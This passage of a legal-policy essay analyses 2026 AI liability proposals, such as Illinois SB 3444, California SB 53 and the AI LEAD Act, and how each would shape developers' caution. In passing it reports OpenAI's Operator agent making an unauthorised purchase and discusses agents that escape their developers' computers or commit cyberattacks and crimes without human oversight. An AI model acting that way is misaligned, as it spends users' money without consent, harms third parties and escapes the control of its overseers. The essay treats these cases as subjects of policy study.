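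OpenAI then supported a bill in Illinois, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from much of their liability for catastrophes. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Weil told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible".

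Under SB 3444, the developer in the power-grid example could carelessly leave out the $20 million monitoring system and owe nothing for the $10 billion attack, as long as its conduct wasn't reckless and it had published the documents. Since publishing them would remove nearly all of its liability, monitoring would save it almost nothing. Because of the threshold, a careless developer could also owe $900 million for an attack that did that much damage but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion.

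OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, and a spokesperson defended its approach in April 2026. After an outcry, the company changed its position. In written testimony the next month, it said that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" and that it had been silent on that provision (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). It said it had backed the bill to help align state rules with national standards.

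There is some evidence for this explanation. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked California's governor to let developers satisfy state law by following federal or international safety frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 3444 contained a similar provision for companies that accepted the EU's requirements or made an agreement with a federal agency. But companies had to publish the safety documents to get the protection from liability, so a supporter could hardly have overlooked that protection. It is fair to say that OpenAI supported a bill limiting its liability for catastrophes and withdrew its support for the limit about a month later.

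Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed another, SB 3261, which Munis says would have made developers liable when their models injured children. Companies rarely ask for more liability, so this is some evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction. But SB 3261 would also have cost Anthropic less than its rivals, because Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use its chatbot.

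Both companies eventually supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires large developers to follow a published safety framework and pay outside auditors to check that they do. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that legislators passed the bill, which would take effect on 1 January 2027, and that the governor said he would sign it. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also publicly supported California's SB 53. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might want to prevent a catastrophe but might also benefit from hindering its competitors.

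Clear duties to publish plans and undergo audits appeal to a company that fears vague standards, as Baker and Raskolnikov's theory predicts. Years before anyone could bring a case over a catastrophe, OpenAI took such liability seriously enough to support a bill that would have removed most of it. Its lobbying is not evidence that it cares only about avoiding lawsuits, however, because the audits could also make developers safer if the auditors look for dangers that the developers would rather not find.

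## Which liability rules would bring more caution and less defence?

In October 2026 the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubted whether American law covers AI agents that cause harm on their own. Legislators had already proposed many changes. Some would protect developers that pass an audit, while others would make developers easier to sue or give them duties that apply before anyone gets hurt.

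The table gives estimates of how each kind of proposal would affect the four responses to legal risk. The estimates are judgements based on theory and on other industries, because nobody has measured how frontier developers respond to any of these rules.

| Proposal | Real precautions | Paperwork and tests for show | Withdrawing useful services | Avoiding knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for audited developers | More of those the auditor requires, fewer of the rest | More, if auditors mainly check documents | Less | Less, if auditors require searching tests |
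| General duty of reasonable care | Slightly more | More | Little change | Slightly more |
| Wider rights to sue | More, up to what the developer can pay | Less, if care is no defence | More | Less, if victims can win without the developer's test results |
| Reporting duties with small penalties | Slightly more | More | Little change | Less |
| Extra damages or directors' liability for not investigating | More, if developers find dangers they can fix | More, if evaluators are lenient | Slightly more | Much less |
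| Contracts in place of tort law | More for customers, fewer for strangers | Less | Less | Depends on what customers ask |
| Government power to block models | More | Slightly more | More, if officials are too cautious | Less, if outsiders run the tests |

### Immunity for audited developers

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examines two proposals. One of them, California's 2025 bill SB 813, would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit AI developers. Developers could volunteer for an audit of how well they had reduced risks such as cyberattacks and catastrophes. Those that passed would get a certificate they could use as a defence if someone sued them in California over an injury or property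 damage.

The federal RISE Act, also from 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use them, and the professionals would bear the responsibility. In return, developers would have to publish details of each system's training data, limitations and known ways of failing. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or fraudulently.

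The power-grid example shows when a safe harbour encourages safety. Suppose a developer must pay for the harm from any attack unless an auditor has certified it, in which case it pays nothing. If the auditor requires the $20 million monitoring system, the developer buys it, because without a certificate it would face $100 million of expected damages. But it won't also give electricity companies early access to the model, which would cost $15 million and avert $25 million of expected harm, because it is no longer liable for that harm. If the auditor requires only a written policy, the developer won't buy the monitoring system either.

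Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional immunity could freeze safety practice in this way while researchers still know little about AI safety. The conditions will be right only if the auditor knows which precautions are worth their cost and can tell whether the developer has taken them. Juries lack this knowledge too, but an auditor can at least hire experts and update the list of required precautions before an accident. A list works for known precautions, such as securing model weights against theft, but not for dangers that nobody knows how to prevent.

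A safe harbour may do more good by encouraging developers to look for risks. In the earlier testing example, a developer whose results would help victims in court expected to pay $11.5 million if it ran the test and $5 million if it didn't. If the developer gained immunity by running the test and adding any safeguard it called for, testing would cost it $4 million on average, so it would test. But if it also needed a certificate costing more than $1 million, it would again choose not to test. Immunity would also mean that victims of any remaining attacks got nothing from the developer.

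Haykel doubts that auditors would be strict enough. Under SB 813 they would need paying clients, so they might compete by being lenient. New models could make the auditors' methods obsolete within weeks or months, and the attorney general might not have the expertise to notice. Reckless developers might not volunteer to be audited, although they could still be sued in the ordinary way.

Even a conscientious audit can miss a failure. OpenAI cleared its agent Operator for limited release with safeguards against unauthorised purchases, but Operator still spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. An outside auditor with less access and expertise than OpenAI could easily have cleared the agent too.

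Haykel suggests exploring more limited kinds of immunity, such as a cap on what certified developers could owe, which Haykel says would preserve some deterrence. A cap would do very little to deter catastrophes, however. With a $1 billion cap, the monitoring system would save the developer only $5 million in expected damages, less than its $20 million cost. The developer would buy it only if the cap exceeded $4 billion.

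A better certificate for catastrophic harms would give developers immunity only from their own customers' claims. The victims of a grid attack could still sue, so the developer would still have reason to buy the monitoring and offer early access. But this certificate would be worth less to developers, so fewer would submit to an audit to get it.

Courts can also reward good practice without granting immunity. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that, by default, complying with regulations is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. Haykel would go further in the victims' favour. If they showed that their injury resulted from a departure from published, peer-reviewed methods or industry best practice, courts would presume the developer liable unless it proved otherwise. This gives developers a reason to follow the best published advice while leaving them responsible for what it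 omits.

### Duties of care and wider rights to sue

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so a duty like this mainly removes doubt about whether a developer owes that care to the victims of someone else's crime. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A jury would still have to choose between the worried experts and the reassuring ones, and the developer would still have a reason to spend money on paperwork.

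More specific duties would help encourage caution rather than defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a statute could require developers to evaluate their models for misuse and misbehaviour, install reasonably effective safeguards and protect the weights of high-risk models from theft. They also suggest a duty to discuss these risks adequately before major decisions, but a developer could more easily satisfy that duty on paper, with the minutes of a meeting.

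In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a federal duty of care, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, the government could block models it judged unsafe, and federal law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September. The effect on developers would depend largely on whether victims could sue under the new duty and whether the override would reach state tort law. If victims lost their state claims and only the government could enforce the duty, developers might have less to fear from a catastrophe than they do now.

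An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, treated state law differently. It would make developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm but let states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The AI LEAD Act would widen victims' rights more directly. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products in law (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a covered product as an AI system, which would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, at least for claims under the Act. Victims could sue over a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken express promise,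 among other grounds, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

The bill also addresses Weil's worry that victims will lose whenever nobody can name a safer design. In the version on congress.wiki, victims would not have to name one if the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. But the defect must have existed when the developer sold or distributed the system, so this rule might not cover an agent that escaped from the developer's own computers. It also would not help much if a human attacker used a model that was working as intended.

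On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day.

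Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a harsher bill by 1 October. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Its prospects are uncertain because Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The threat of prison can deter managers whose company could never pay the damages, but it also makes written evidence of a risk more dangerous to them.

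Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a direct financial incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. That is true only if a developer that doesn't test is still likely to lose in court. In the testing example, victims win 75% of the time only if the developer has tested. Suppose a rule like the one in the AI LEAD Act let them win 75% of the time whether or not it had. The developer would then expect to pay $15 million without the test and $11.5 million with it, so it would test.

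Wider rights to sue can reduce developers' deliberate ignorance if victims no longer depend on the developers' own documents for evidence. Victims would still have to show that an AI model was involved, which may be impossible for the victims of a hacker. Developers would also have more reason to withdraw services that earn little, as DuPont did when it stopped supplying implant makers.

### Reporting duties with small penalties

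California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to have safety plans for catastrophes. California's law counts an incident as major if it kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage.

Both laws also cover models that act on their own, according to the definitions Ramakrishnan quotes. California's definition includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York's includes unsupervised conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

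SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so no one would spend $20 million on monitoring because of the law alone. But courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that ignored the law might pay far more in a later lawsuit.

Disclosure could also make the standard of care clearer. If developers published their plans, jurors could compare their precautions and see when some companies already use a safeguard that others call impractical. Haykel thinks people underrate this benefit because they usually think of transparency as a way to prevent harm, not to help courts afterwards.

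The effect of liability rules depends on what developers disclose. A developer that expects a plaintiff's lawyer to quote its safety plan has reason to make few promises and keep them vague. Haykel adds that AI companies have no standard way to report risks, so their documents are hard to compare. A law that required every developer to answer the same specific questions, such as how it protects its weights, would make evasion harder than one that required a general plan.

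Schwarcz and Wolff value reporting for a different reason. Insurers and governments need records of AI incidents before they can tell which safeguards work. Twenty years ago, American regulators could have required companies to report cyberattacks, but they assumed that the private sector, led by insurers, would collect the data. Schwarcz and Wolff don't want regulators to repeat that mistake with AI.

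The Great American AI Act, a draft that a Republican and a Democratic House member released in June 2026, would require outside audits and protect whistleblowers. It would also override some state AI laws, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Protecting whistleblowers could help where lawyers have kept bad news out of written reports, because employees who heard it in a meeting could still pass it on.

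### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could punish developers for not looking for danger. If a victim sued and won, a developer that had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident would owe damages on top of compensation. It would also owe extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.

The extra damages would have to be large. In the testing example, the developer would test only if damages for untested models were more than 2.3 times the victims' losses. For the $1 billion attack, that is more than $2.3 billion, which a developer with $5 billion could pay. Compensating the victims of the $10 billion grid attack would already bankrupt that developer, so extra damages would not increase what it pays.

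For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan therefore suggests making directors and senior managers personally liable if their company wrongfully caused the disaster and had not hired outside evaluators. A director with $20 million couldn't pay for much of the damage from a $10 billion attack, but she could lose everything she owned. Hiring evaluators is a cheap way to avoid that, so directors would almost certainly do it. The legislature would also have to restrict insurance for directors, because otherwise the company could buy them cover.

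This proposal gives directors a strong incentive to have their models evaluated, but a much weaker one to act on the results. A developer could hire evaluators, learn that its model was dangerous, and release it anyway because it couldn't lose more than its assets. Its directors might also look for evaluators who were independent enough to satisfy a court but unlikely to find anything serious. The requirement would work better if a public body chose the evaluators and received their reports.

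Ramakrishnan also suggests penalties or extra damages for a developer that, before a catastrophe, had not used a specific safety precaution that at least one comparable developer was using. Its directors could also be personally liable. The rule would apply only if the precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe, so developers wouldn't have to copy a rival's showy but useless measures.

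This rule would combine well with SB 53, because developers would learn from each other's published plans which precautions they might have to adopt. It would also give careful companies an advantage, because when one started monitoring for grid attacks, its competitors would face more liability until they did the same. But developers might quietly agree not to adopt expensive precautions. The rule also ignores cost, so it could make a small developer copy a safeguard that is worthwhile only for a large one.

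Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change could fully counteract the incentive to remain ignorant. These penalties apply only after a victim wins a lawsuit, and a developer that thinks a catastrophe is extremely unlikely will give them little weight.

### Leaving it to contract

The writer Dean Ball is more worried that tort law will slow innovation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he proposes that companies using AI agents commercially settle most liability by contract. AI systems acting for each side would negotiate the terms, so a florist might get generous cover for mistakes and a hospital much less. In exchange, developers would be shielded from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models' reliability and security.

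Compensation set in advance could work well between a developer and its business customers. A customer would know what it would receive if the model made a costly mistake, and it wouldn't have to win a lawsuit first. Developers that offered better protection could attract more customers, so they would have a reason to make their models reliable. They would also have less reason to refuse risky uses, because they could charge more for them.

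Third parties don't negotiate the contract between a developer and its customer. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would avert $5 million of expected harm, all of it to people who have never dealt with either company. If neither company can be held liable in tort, both are better off skipping the safeguard and sharing the $1 million saved.

A reader commenting under the essay objected that SB 1047 was about careless developers and injured third parties, so arguments for contract between a developer and its customers hardly apply. A bystander has no duty to sign anything, and the terms she would accept depend on who bears the loss if she refuses. The developer can also usually prevent the harm more easily than she can.

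Ball says that contracts could provide for compensating third parties, but neither negotiating party has much reason to offer them generous compensation unless the law requires it. A law that set the amounts would do much of what tort law does now. Haykel's proposal for immunity only from customers' claims keeps the most useful part of Ball's idea, since it lets business partners share risk as they like while bystanders keep the right to sue.

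Ball doesn't think contracts alone can deal with catastrophes, and he believes liability does little to prevent them because managers tend not to think about such enormous losses. He suggests a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards tied to a safe harbour. A regulator might set the standards, or the companies might agree on them as best practice. Agreement among the companies would let a few competitors set their own legal standard, which the court refused to allow in *The T.J. Hooper*.

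### Liability first or regulation first?

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, with other policies filling the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should supplement regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil wrote his 2024 article partly as a reply to theirs.

Weil starts from the fact that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. With climate change, a government can tax each ton of carbon dioxide because economists can estimate its damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI, where it is hard to measure how much risk a developer's decision adds but easier to find out who caused a harm once it happens. This reasoning fits an agent that escapes from its developer's computers much better than it fits the grid attacker, whose victims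 may never learn which model he used.

Weil also argues that regulators know less than developers. Regulators can make companies adopt established safety practices, but they can't require methods that nobody has invented. A developer that expects to pay for every harm has a reason to invent such methods. Weil accepts that only strict liability, not negligence, gives developers this reason.

This is a good argument against relying on rules alone, but it assumes that developers expect to pay. A developer that thinks catastrophe is almost impossible won't fund research to prevent it, and one with $5 billion won't worry about damage beyond that amount, even if the total is $200 billion. Weil proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages after smaller accidents. He admits that the insurance requirement is partly advance regulation, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

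Weil also names dangers that lawsuits can't address. A developer may be unable to stop a foreign government's hackers however much it would owe in damages, so he thinks the state may have to set security rules and help with the defence. Or suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from them, and OpenAI releases a dangerous model in its hurry to stay ahead. No court would hold Meta responsible for the result, and Weil thinks this may justify regulating open publication directly.

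Van der Merwe and colleagues see liability and regulation as complementary. Courts can judge each case on its details, and a company would find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than a single agency. But lawsuits take years, and most settle without producing a ruling that other companies can follow. Regulations can give courts a clearer minimum for reasonable care, while liability gives developers a reason to comply and to do more than the minimum. In the grid example, a regulator could require the monitoring system, and the threat of damages could persuade the developer to offer early access as well, provided that complying with the regulation didn't make the developer immune from liability.

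Several proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model after a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. A bill drafted by Anthropic would rely on outside evaluators, who would be registered with the department but might be paid by the developer. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report a danger, and a federal judge would then decide whether to stop the release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

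Blocking a model works even if its developer is bankrupt or doubts the danger, the two cases in which liability is weakest. But it doesn't settle the disagreement among experts. Anthropic's draft applies to models that could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control. Almost any advanced model could conceivably do that, so a judge would still have to decide how likely it was. The judge would have less information than a jury deciding after a catastrophe, but could act before anyone was harmed.

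Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability can make many AI systems much safer, but they concede that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards. Partly for that reason, the two would start with reporting.

Ramakrishnan's view has changed as models have become more capable. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that legislators should build on tort law instead. In 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were now emerging while understanding of AI safety was still immature. He now wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce the risks they create, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.
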